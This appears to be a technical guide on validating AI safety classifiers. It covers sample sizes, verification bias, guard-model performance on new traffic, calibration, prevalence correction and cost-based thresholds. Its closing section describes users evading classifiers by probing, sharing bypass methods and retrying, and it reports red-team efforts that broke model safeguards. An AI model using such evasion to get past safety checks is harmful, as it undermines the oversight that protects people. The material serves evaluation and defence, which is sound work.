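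To show a sensitivity of at least 90%, a classifier has to catch 281 of the 300 harmful items, or 93.7%, which puts the lower end of the 95% interval at or above 90%. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a medical rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. If a classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful items, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%, so a test that meets the rule's minimum can still fail to settle whether sensitivity is at least 90%.

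The numbers apply to each group separately, so three languages on two product surfaces make six groups and require 1,800 harmful items in total. More groups also increase the chance that a good classifier fails at least one by bad luck. A classifier that truly catches 95% of harmful items in every group would reach 281 out of 300 in any one group about 88% of the time, so it would more likely than not fall short in at least one of the six. Larger samples reduce this risk. A team could also decide beforehand that the classifier must meet the pass mark overall and a somewhat lower floor in each group. It should not draw new samples for a failed group until one passes.

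These calculations assume independent items, but 300 attempts by one user are closer to a single item. In the first kidney trial, the 136 obstructed cases came from 45 patients. Testers should count users or accounts as well as exchanges, and widen the interval to account for repeated attempts by the same user.

### Sensitivity when people read mostly flagged items

Companies usually review what their classifier flags because they expect to find harm there. Suppose that in the silent run above, reviewers read 1,000 of the 5,000 flagged exchanges and find that half are harmful. They also read 10,000 unflagged exchanges and find two harmful ones. The classifier flagged 500 of the 502 harmful exchanges they found, so its sensitivity appears to be 99.6%.

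That figure is badly wrong because the reviewers read a fifth of the flagged exchanges but only a thousandth of the rest. To estimate totals for all the traffic, each flagged exchange they read has to be counted 5 times and each unflagged one 1,000 times.

| | Exchanges | Read | Harmful among those read | Estimated harmful in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
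| Not flagged | 9,995,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 1,999 |

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{2{,}500}{2{,}500 + 1{,}999} \approx 56\%$$

Even the 56% estimate is very uncertain, because it depends on only two harmful exchanges. Two in a sample of 10,000 gives a 95% interval for the true rate of about 0.24 to 7.2 per 10,000. The classifier could therefore have missed anywhere from about 240 to 7,200 harmful exchanges, and its sensitivity could be anywhere from 26% to 91%. If the readers had found one harmful exchange instead of two, the estimate would have been 71%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%, although the true sensitivity could still have been as low as 40%.

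Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in which 500 people have a scan and doctors mostly take biopsies from those with abnormal results. The scan appears to catch 91% of cancers, but correcting for the bias lowers this to 57%. In variations of this example, reducing the number of cancers that the scan missed but biopsies found from two to one raised the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. In their simulations of 5,000 patients, of whom 10% had the definitive test, the corrected AUC was right on average, but single studies mostly ranged from 0.58 to 0.86 around a true value of 0.75.

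So the correction is sound, but it needs enough misses to give a stable estimate. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a heart study with 32 missed cases and a corrected sensitivity of 65%. With 25 or 40 missed cases, the result would have moved only to 68% or 62%. Finding about 30 misses in the silent run would require reading 150,000 unflagged exchanges and would narrow the range to between 47% and 65%. A large company could do that once for an important classifier, but probably not for every language and release.

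Readers' errors can also badly distort the result. If they wrongly call one in a thousand harmless exchanges harmful, they will report about ten false misses alongside the two real ones, and the estimated sensitivity will drop from 56% to 17%. An expert therefore needs to check every apparent miss. Readers should also see flagged and unflagged exchanges mixed together, with the classifier's verdicts hidden. Otherwise they may skim the unflagged ones, and every harmful exchange they overlook there will inflate the estimated sensitivity.

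Giving the unflagged exchanges a simpler check than the flagged ones can save a great deal of work. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, takes this approach. A keyword screen flags a fraction of a percent of the reports. The flagged reports all get eight questions, with people auditing the answers, while a large random sample of the others gets only one question, whether the report mentions pregnancy at all. The sample can be used to estimate how many reports the screen missed. But *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, warns that using different reference standards for the two groups can bias the results in either direction. A team that tries this should run both checks on some of the same exchanges to see how often they disagree.

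### Enriched and synthetic positives

Because random samples contain so little harm, testers usually search for it directly. They can search logs for suspicious words, collect conversations that users reported, or read traffic from banned accounts. For scanners that look for violations in AI agents' transcripts, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) similarly says that random sampling works when violations are common, but that they are probably rare in most cases. It suggests planning with the lower bound on sensitivity, the lowest value consistent with the results on a given number of positives.

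An enriched set, built by searching traffic for likely harm, gives reviewers many harmful exchanges without much reading, but the sensitivity measured on it applies only to the kinds of harm that the search can find. A keyword search misses misuse in disguised wording, which the classifier is also likely to miss, so the measured sensitivity will probably be too high. Weighting cannot correct this, because nobody knows how likely each harmful exchange was to enter the set. Searching in several unrelated ways and reporting each result separately reduces the problem.

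Sampling by the classifier's own score avoids that difficulty, because the team sets each exchange's chance of being selected. Suppose 50,000 of the unflagged exchanges have scores just below the threshold. The team reads 5,000 of them and finds 150 harmful ones, then reads another 5,000 from the remaining 9,945,000 and finds none. This gives an estimate of 1,500 missed exchanges and a sensitivity of about 63%. But finding none in the second sample is still consistent with about 7,300 harmful exchanges in the larger group, so the sensitivity could be as low as 22%. Reading near the threshold finds more of the classifier's narrow misses, but it does little to rule out harmful exchanges that score well below the threshold.

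Synthetic positives are useful for harms that rarely appear in logs, such as requests for help with biological weapons, but they may be easier to classify than real cases. Tuzhykov's whole test set is synthetic, with 2,332 cases, almost all written by Claude and Gemini. Tuteliq Detect caught 93.6% of the harmful cases written by Claude and 89.5% of those written by Gemini. On a small control set from a third model, Qwen, it caught 19 out of 28, or 67.9%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the interval for the Qwen figure runs from 49% to 82% and the Qwen cases were only in English. Still, a company that had used only Claude for its test cases would have reported 94%, and there was no text from real scammers or bullies to show which figure is closer to the truth.

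Synthetic labels also need checking. Tuzhykov prompted the models to write harmless messages that differed from harmful ones by only a few words, but another model classified 38 of Gemini's first 71 as still harmful. He rewrote the instructions and generated the messages again. The software firm ImproveIT Solutions commissioned and paid for the study, but he released the data and code so that others can repeat it.

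Synthetic and enriched sets are better for rejecting a classifier than for approving one. A classifier that misses a third of the obvious cases in such a set will probably miss many real ones, but catching nearly all of them is much weaker evidence that it will perform well on real traffic.

### Guard models away from home

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, trained and tested a self-harm detector on 40,000 Reddit posts. They treated posts from a forum about suicide as self-harm and posts from a forum for teenagers as harmless. They then ran the detector on the kind of data it was meant for, using 20,000 items from a company's internal logs of prompts and replies.

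| | Reddit test posts | Chat logs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96.0% | 36.0% |
| False positive rate | 1.77% | 0.37% |
| PPV | 98.1% | 30.2% |

The false positive rate fell, although Zhang and Ren call the detector almost unusable and blame false refusals. The published percentages imply that only 89 of the 20,000 items involved self-harm, and that the detector caught 32 of these and raised 74 false flags. With so few positives, even the error rates from Reddit would have given a PPV of only about 20%, which is enough to explain the drop. The detector's real deterioration was in sensitivity, where the interval for 89 items is wide, from about 27% to 46%, but still far below the earlier 96%.

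Part of the cause may be the style of machine-written text. When Zhang and Ren had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts, sensitivity fell from 96% to 70%, while the false positive rate hardly changed. But one of their published paraphrases leaves out whole sentences, including one about feeling alone, so some of the drop in sensitivity may come from missing content.

The chat-log result may even be too favourable, because the researchers kept only items on which all five labellers agreed, which removed the ambiguous cases. They then retrained the detector with some of its false positives from the logs as a third, neutral class, and sensitivity on the logs rose to 93% and PPV to 82%. This is encouraging, but it is odd that the detector caught far more self-harm when the added examples were all harmless. The researchers also do not say whether they kept the training examples apart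 from the 20,000 test items. The retrained detector needs a new external test.

Comparing accuracy on two test sets can exaggerate a drop if the sets contain different proportions of harmful prompts. Young's comparison, in which Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones, has this problem. About 800 of his 1,300 public prompts were harmful, as were 135 of the 145 new ones. A model that never flagged anything would therefore have scored 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones.

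His published rates separate the two effects. Qwen3Guard's performance did collapse, with sensitivity falling from about 91% to about 30%. Accuracy for Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 51% to 25%, but its sensitivity fell only from about 22% to 19%, so nearly all of its apparent drop came from the change in the mix.

The new prompts are also debatable as tests of harm. Young wrote them himself, in styles he expected to get past the models, such as requests phrased as business or research. One of his examples is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which many companies would want their assistant to answer. A guard model that let it through may have been following its own policy correctly, so the low scores partly measure a disagreement about what is harmful.

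Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, used balanced sets to avoid the mixing problem. He took about 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and gave the same items to every model. For the four guard models he left out a benchmark about everyday morality, which they were not designed for. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma, from Google, missed 50.2%. WildGuard missed 10.9% and Aegis 16.7%, but each had trained on data that overlapped with one of the benchmarks. (Hu also measured calibration, on which the guard models did better than general-purpose models.)

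Three of the guard models appear in both studies.

| Guard model | Harmful items missed, Hu | Harmful items missed, Young | Harmless items flagged, Hu | Harmless items flagged, Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 78.2% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 67.8% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 22.0% | 13.1% | 8.2% |

WildGuard missed the least in both tests, but Llama Guard and ShieldGemma ranked in the opposite order. Most of Young's harmful prompts are jailbreaks, while Hu's items also include insults, disguised slurs and harmful replies. The classifiers' policies also differ. ShieldGemma's covers only four kinds of harm, so many of its misses in Hu's test were outside that policy. A buyer whose own policy covers those harms would still have to count them as misses.

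Neither study used live traffic, and both used single prompts or short exchanges in English. Hu's six benchmarks contain about 600 harmful items in all, enough to establish that miss rates are high on that material, but each benchmark has only about 100. The studies are good reasons to distrust a guard model's published score, but a company can't predict its own miss rate from them.

### What a pass can mean

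Like Collins and colleagues, Van Calster and colleagues hold that no prediction model is ever simply validated, and they give three reasons: patients differ from place to place, people measure the same things differently, and both patients and measurements change over time. A single external validation therefore shows only how a model performs in one setting at one time.

The reported differences are large. Researchers tested one model for predicting deaths from covid-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its pooled AUC was 0.77, but its expected AUC in a new group ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. Another model, which detected hip fractures in X-rays, had an AUC of 0.78. This fell to 0.52 when researchers compared patients who were similar in health and in hospital details such as the scanner used. The model had apparently learned much more about which patients get which X-rays than about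 fractures.

All three reasons apply to safety classifiers. Users differ between products, raters and policies differ between companies, and both change after release.

Van Calster and colleagues also say that common pass marks, such as an AUC above 0.7 or 0.8, have no scientific basis. They question why some journals require every paper on a new model to include an external validation, because this may lead researchers to report the one setting where the model did well. An AI company that can choose which product's or month's results to publish has the same temptation, and naming the test populations beforehand is the simplest protection.

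A gate is still useful even if no model is ever validated. Van Calster and colleagues want more validation, and they recommend a local study before anyone uses a model somewhere new. They accept that good, similar results from tens of varied places would be reassuring, though they wouldn't guarantee good results in the next place. For an AI company with one large product, the local study is the silent run. A company that downloads a guard model has to do its own silent run, because the model's developer has never seen that company's traffic.

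A pass at this gate should therefore apply only to the version, threshold and kind of traffic tested, such as English and Spanish chat in April. The company can then use the classifier on English and Spanish chat to send conversations to human reviewers or to a weaker model. In Mandarin and on the API, the classifier's outputs should trigger no action until it passes there too. If the team retrains it to improve its performance on a group that failed, they need to test the new version on fresh traffic from every group, including those where the old version passed.

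## Calibration and the choice of threshold

The second gate tests a classifier at a fixed threshold, which the company has to choose. If the scores are calibrated, the company can decide how likely harm must be to justify a block and set the threshold at that probability. Without calibration, a score is a poor guide to the probability of harm. On ordinary traffic, a score of 0.9 can correspond to a probability below 1%.

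### Right order, wrong probabilities

AUC does not show whether scores are all too high or all too low. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten. The AUC stays the same, but a doctor would tell a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer that his risk was 4%, and the man would decline a biopsy he needed.

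Two British models of heart disease risk show the same problem. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a test on two million patients in which the NICE Framingham model had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2 had 0.771. Only Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual cut-off of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, almost twice as many as the 110 selected by QRISK2, despite its slightly better AUC.

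### Measuring calibration

Suppose raters label a random sample of 10,000 exchanges and group them by the classifier's score.

| Score | Exchanges | Average score | Harmful | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 9,700 | 0.005 | 29 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 200 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 60 | 0.70 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Above 0.9 | 40 | 0.95 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

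Calibration-in-the-large compares the average score with the overall share of harmful items. Here the average score is 1.9% and the share is 0.8%, so the classifier overestimates the share of harmful items by a factor of more than two.

The calibration slope measures whether the scores are too spread out. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which is 0 when $p$ is 0.5 and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. The tester fits a logistic regression to the labels:

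$$\text{log-odds of harm} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{log-odds of the score}$$

The slope, $\beta$, is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, which is typical of an overfitted model. In the table it is about 0.7. The slope can be 1 even when all the scores are too high, so it should not be reported alone. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, found that 17 of 33 medical validation papers reported the slope as their only measure of calibration.

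A reliability diagram plots the average score in each group against the observed share. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. All four points here lie below it, and the one for the highest scores is farthest from it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number, the average gap weighted by the number of items in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{average score}_b - \text{observed share}_b\,\right|$$

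The company acts only on the high scores, and most of the 40 exchanges that scored above 0.9 were harmless. The table's ECE is still only 0.011, because those exchanges are 0.4% of the sample and hardly affect the average. If none of them had been harmful, the ECE would have risen only to 0.012. A useless classifier that gave every exchange a score of 0.008 would have an ECE of zero.

A tester should therefore separately report the observed share of high-scoring exchanges that are harmful, with its uncertainty. If 16 of 40 such exchanges are harmful, the 95% interval runs from 26% to 55%.

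### Correcting for a change in prevalence

The commonest reason for inflated scores is that harmful items were far more common in the training data than they are in traffic. Bayes' theorem separates the two influences on the odds of harm:

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid x)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{harmful})}{P(x \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here $x$ is the content and $\pi$ the prevalence. The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more typical the content is of harmful items than of harmless ones, and does not depend on how common harm is. If only the prevalence changes, only the second factor changes. Taking logarithms gives the correction:

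$$\text{log-odds}(p_{\text{new}}) = \text{log-odds}(p_{\text{old}}) + \text{log-odds}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \text{log-odds}(\pi_{\text{old}})$$

A score of 0.9 from a model whose training data were half harmful has log-odds of 2.20. Correcting it for a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 means subtracting the log-odds of the training prevalence, which are 0, and adding those of the new prevalence, which are −6.91. The corrected log-odds are −4.71, a probability of about 0.9%.

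| Score from a model trained on half harmful data | Chance of harm at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of harm at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 91% | 50% |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives this simple correction from Bayes' theorem for any number of classes, and *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) traces it to earlier work by Saerens and colleagues and by Elkan. However, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ may not be the share of harmful items in the training set. If the developer gave harmful items extra weight in training, the weights determine $\pi_{\text{old}}$, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) points out. A company that downloads a guard model may not know the training mix or the weights, in which case it has to estimate the shift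 from labelled traffic.

The table also shows that the useful range of scores is very close to 1. A guard that rounds its scores to two decimals cannot separate a 50% chance of harm from a 91% chance. A guard whose scores cluster at 0 and 1 has the same problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes a guard for text and images with a scoring formula that avoids this clustering and leaves room for intermediate values.

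### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that traffic has the same mix of attacks and the same mix of innocent requests as the training data, and that only the ratio of harmful to harmless items differs. This is often untrue. Suppose the harmless training examples were recipes and homework, but the product's users include many virologists. If harmless items are ten times as likely to score around 0.9 as they were in training, the chance of harm at that score is about 0.09%, not the 0.9% that the correction gives.

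The assumption also fails for some medical tests. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found that sensitivity or specificity varied with prevalence. Correcting for prevalence can even move predictions in the wrong direction. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed on patients, 31% of whom had the disease. In Innsbruck, 44% of patients had it, so the correction would have raised every prediction, but the model was already overestimating risk there.

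A rise in high scores can also have two different explanations. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, studied how to estimate the share of toxic comments on social media from a classifier's scores. One approach assumes, like the prevalence correction, that the distribution of scores stays the same among toxic comments and among harmless ones. The other assumes a stable calibration curve, meaning that comments with a given score keep the same chance of being toxic.

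Suppose a classifier catches 60% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. When 10% of comments are toxic, it flags 10.5% of all comments. If it later flags 16%, the first assumption, that its error rates are unchanged, implies that 20% of comments are now toxic. The second, that flagged and unflagged comments are each as likely to be toxic as before, implies about 13%. For a safety classifier, the first assumption fits a month in which the same attackers try twice as often, and the second is closer to a news event that brings in more borderline questions of every kind. The company cannot tell from the flags alone which has happened, so it needs fresh labels. Wu and Resnick show that the choice of assumption matters less with a more accurate classifier.

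The best experimental support for the correction comes from medical imaging. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained networks for 30 tasks and tested them on data in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. Calibration error grew with the imbalance. A correction that used the expected prevalence needed no new labels and kept the error close to zero, even when the prevalence estimate was slightly off. Thresholds tuned on balanced data did not carry over. However, the researchers created the imbalance by removing images from a single dataset, so the distribution of images within each class did not change. The imbalances they tested were also small compared with those in safety classification, where there may be a thousand or ten thousand harmless items for each harmful one.

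### How well calibrated current guard models are

Studies of guard models usually measure confidence in the label the model chose, not the probability of harm. A score of 0.005 then counts as 99.5% confidence in "harmless". This makes little difference on balanced test sets, but it would be badly misleading on live traffic. In the worked table, splitting the exchanges into two groups at 90% confidence puts the 40 highest scores in the same group as 9,700 easy harmless exchanges, and the expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.011 to 0.002.

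Hu measured calibration this way on his set of items, half of them harmful. Guard models averaged an ECE of 0.13 on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for general-purpose language models, which were all overconfident. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the general models, confidently flagged nearly everything, so its ECE was only 0.03 on harmful items but 0.73 on harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B, another general model, had the lowest ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking but missed 54% of harmful items, so a low ECE is no evidence that a classifier catches harm.

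*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guards on seven datasets that were new to the guards. One guard, the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, is built on a masked diffusion model, which learns by filling in hidden words. It estimates how well the text fits the labels "unsafe" and "safe" and subtracts one estimate from the other, rather than predicting a label. For six of the datasets, the ranking column below gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a guard ranks harmful items above harmless ones.

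| Guard | Ranking (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.088 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.877 | 0.119 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.814 | 0.258 |

Lek and colleagues conclude that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, though among the strongest classifiers, give less reliable confidence. This fits Qwen3Guard, which ranked best but had a higher ECE than several weaker guards. It fits WildGuard less well, because its ECE was the third lowest of the 13. Weak ranking does not imply good calibration either, since Granite Guardian 2B did badly on both.

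The averages hide large differences between datasets. Qwen3Guard's ECE was 0.03 on one set of replies and 0.27 on a set of prompts from OpenAI. The two studies also differ on which guard is best calibrated. Hu measured 0.092 for WildGuard and 0.155 for Llama Guard 3, while Lek and colleagues found Llama Guard 3 slightly better calibrated. Buyers should assume that a published ECE depends on the test set as much as on the guard.

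Wording also affects a classifier's scores. In an example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a guard model gave two polite refusals safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41. Pinneri and Louizos trained six guard models to score paraphrases similarly, and calibration error fell by up to 40%, although the training was not meant to improve calibration.

### Recalibration and the labels it needs

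Recalibration adjusts the scores and leaves the classifier alone. The methods differ mainly in how many numbers they have to estimate.

| Method | What it does | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence correction | Adds a known amount to every log-odds | None beyond an estimate of prevalence |
| Intercept update | Adds an amount estimated from labelled traffic | Roughly 100 to 200 harmful items |
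| Temperature scaling | Divides every log-odds by one number | A few hundred items |
| Platt scaling | Estimates both a shift and a slope | Somewhat more than an intercept update |
| Isotonic regression | Fits any curve that never falls as the score rises | At least 200 harmful and 200 harmless items, and more at high scores |

The figures are rough. The last row borrows the minimum that Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite for drawing a calibration curve.

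Temperature scaling is popular because it is easy and often works. Hu fitted one temperature to each general-purpose model on half of his items, about 700, and ECE on the other half fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But the method only divides the log-odds by the temperature. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so it stays at 0.5 whatever the prevalence of harm. A temperature fitted to half-harmful data will therefore not calibrate the scores for traffic in which harm is rare. Godau and colleagues found the same in their experiments and added a shift.

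*UniGuard* (2026) compares temperature scaling with contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. The developer gives the guard an empty input or "N/A", checks whether its output is biased towards "safe" or "unsafe", and subtracts that bias. This can remove a built-in bias towards one answer, but an empty input contains no information about how common harmful content is in the traffic.

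The uncertainty of the shift and the slope depends mostly on the number of harmful labels. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives formulas for calculating it. For the worked table, which has 80 harmful exchanges, the formulas give an uncertainty of about a third in either direction for the odds of harm, and a range of 0.63 to 0.78 for the slope. Halving that uncertainty would take four times as many labels.

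A random sample wastes most of the labels on exchanges with very low scores. Wu and Resnick recommend labelling more items from rare score ranges, with the same kind of weighting as in the second gate. Labelling 400 exchanges with scores above 0.9, instead of 40, would take one reader a day or two and narrow that group's interval from 26–55% to about 35–45%.

Adding a constant to the log-odds or dividing them by a positive number keeps the items in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. The decisions don't change either if the team adjusts the threshold in the same way as the scores. If the team recalibrates but keeps the old threshold, the classifier in effect becomes stricter or laxer, and the team needs to repeat the external validation.

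### From costs to a threshold

Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a wrongful block and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. If an item has a probability $p$ of being harmful, letting it through has an expected cost of $p \times C_{FN}$, and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times C_{FP}$. The two are equal at

$$p = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

and above that point blocking is cheaper. If a miss is 4 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 20%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same formula to alerts about computer intrusions, and only after calibrating the scores, because it is meaningless for a score that isn't a probability.

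The loss assigned to a miss, $C_{FN}$, should include only the harm that a block would have prevented. Vickers and colleagues make this point about drugs, since a drug that works twice as well justifies treating patients at half the risk. If half of blocked attackers get the same help elsewhere, $C_{FN}$ is halved.

A raw score can differ greatly from the actual probability of harm if harmful items are more common in the training data than in live traffic. For a model trained on half harmful data, with harm at 1 in 1,000 in live traffic, a 1% probability of harm corresponds to a raw score of 0.91. Many guards have a default threshold of 0.5, which on the same traffic means blocking anything with at least a 0.1% chance of harm. That would be right only if a miss were 999 times as bad as a wrongful block. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guards in South-East Asian languages, also criticises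 the default but recommends a lower threshold, because the F1 scores of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 peaked at about 0.1. Both criticisms can be right, because F1 depends on the share of harmful items in the test set, and a threshold that suits a benchmark may produce far too many false flags in live traffic.

A company can also choose a threshold without using probabilities, by measuring sensitivity and the false positive rate at several candidate thresholds. It still has to count the errors at the exact threshold it will use. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examines a published guardrail for AI agents whose code estimated error rates by linear interpolation between thresholds. For one classifier, the reported false positive rate was 50%, but direct counting gave 1.5% (23 out of 1,500).

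### Net benefit

Net benefit puts both errors on one scale. It counts the harmful items a classifier catches and subtracts the wrongful flags, after converting them at the rate implied by the costs:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, $p_t$ is the threshold from the previous formula, and $p_t/(1-p_t)$ equals $C_{FP}/C_{FN}$. Vickers and colleagues compare net benefit to profit in a single currency. If testers use an enriched sample, they first have to reweight the counts to match real traffic, as *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains for medical studies.

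Suppose a million prompts include 1,000 harmful ones, and two classifiers label each prompt harmful or harmless without giving a score. Classifier A catches 900 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, or 19,980. Classifier B catches 700 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or 999. The table gives the net benefit per million prompts.

| A miss is as bad as | Threshold | Classifier A | Classifier B | Block everything | Block nothing |
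|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 wrongful blocks | 5% | −152 | 647 | −51,579 | 0 |
| 99 wrongful blocks | 1% | 698 | 690 | −9,091 | 0 |
| 999 wrongful blocks | 0.1% | 880 | 699 | 0 | 0 |
| 9,999 wrongful blocks | 0.01% | 898 | 700 | 900 | 0 |

A value of 690 equals the benefit of stopping 690 harmful prompts with no wrongful blocks. In the first row, Classifier A is worse than no classifier, even though it catches 90% of misuse. In the last row, blocking everything is slightly better than using either classifier.

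Classifier A catches 200 more harmful prompts than classifier B but wrongly flags 18,981 more harmless ones, about 95 for each extra catch. To choose between them, the company only has to decide whether a miss is worse than 95 wrongful blocks, not exactly how many wrongful blocks are as bad as a miss.

A poor classifier can look like a good choice if the comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing. Hu compared models by a similar cost formula and found that OLMo-2-7B had the lowest cost when at most 5% of content is harmful, but it wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless items. If 1 in 1,000 items is harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, its cost on his formula is 0.103 per item, compared with 0.010 for flagging nothing.

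### Who sets the cost ratio

In medicine, the doctor and patient can settle the ratio together, because the same patient is harmed by both kinds of error. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, which implies a threshold of 10%. They also argue that a model is useless for decisions if nobody can say what risk would justify acting.

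False positives harm the users who are blocked, while a missed attack may harm people who have never used the product. The company hears from angry customers every day but may never learn of a miss, so it has a reason to give misses too little weight relative to false positives. For spam or insults, the safety and product teams can set this weight along with the pass marks, but for weapons, people outside the company should have a say.

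When people disagree about the ratio, evaluators can report results for a range of ratios. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, fixed seven ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, and calculated the cost of each policy at each ratio. If one classifier is best across the whole range, the disagreement doesn't affect which classifier to choose.

For catastrophic misuse, the plausible range for the cost of a miss may be too wide to settle on a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would do a trillion dollars of damage and a wrongful block costs a user five dollars' worth of time. If one missed conversation in a billion leads to an attack, a miss costs $1,000 on average, as much as 200 wrongful blocks, and the threshold is a 0.5% chance that a prompt is harmful. If one in a million does, a miss costs as much as 200,000 wrongful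 blocks, and the threshold is 0.0005%. In that case, even a classifier that caught 95% of harmful prompts at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 would be no better than blocking everything, because about 0.0005% of the prompts it let through would still be harmful, right at the threshold. It might then be sensible to answer questions on the subject only for vetted users. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, and no validation study of the classifier can show it.

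*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) addresses a similar difficulty in deciding whether to release a model. If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, the paper's formula requires at least 915 tests if the harm rate is 1 in 100, and at least 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The ratio of 100 is only an example, but once someone states a ratio, others can check whether the evidence is sufficient.

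A company that sets a threshold is choosing how many wrongful blocks it will accept to prevent one miss, even if it never discusses that ratio. When Anthropic set Fable 5's threshold to catch requests that were probably benign, it implied that a miss was worse than a wrongful block, but not by how much. Labelling a few hundred exchanges with scores just above the threshold would give an estimate. If 2% of them are harmful, the company is accepting 49 wrongful blocks to prevent one miss, and it can check whether it intended that ratio.

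## Testing against users who try to evade the classifier

A threshold that suits last month's traffic may not suit next month's, because some users will look for ways past the classifier. People who want to misuse an AI model can find out which requests the classifier blocks, try others, and tell each other what works. The comparison with medicine is weakest here, because a disease can't learn how a test works and deliberately evade it.

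A miss rate measured on past traffic puts no upper limit on the future miss rate. Suppose external validation finds that a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests. If the product receives 1,000 such requests a month, about 50 get through. Then someone posts a method that gets past the classifier 90% of the time, and users adopt it for a fifth of the harmful requests. The classifier now misses 180 of those 200 requests and 40 of the other 800, or 22% overall. The original estimate was correct for the traffic it came from, and a larger sample of that traffic would have made it more precise but would not have predicted the increase.

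Misusers can also try again after being blocked. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of 14 attempts would probably succeed. Real attempts are not independent, and account bans limit them, but a classifier's sensitivity on single requests is still a poor guide to how well it will stop a determined person. A better measure is the effort needed to get past it, in hours, skill or money.

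The research organisation FAR.AI measures how much money it takes to break a model's safeguards. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it attacked four models under identical conditions. It broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but failed to break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards the month before, so safeguards that withstand one test may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

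### What the test should specify

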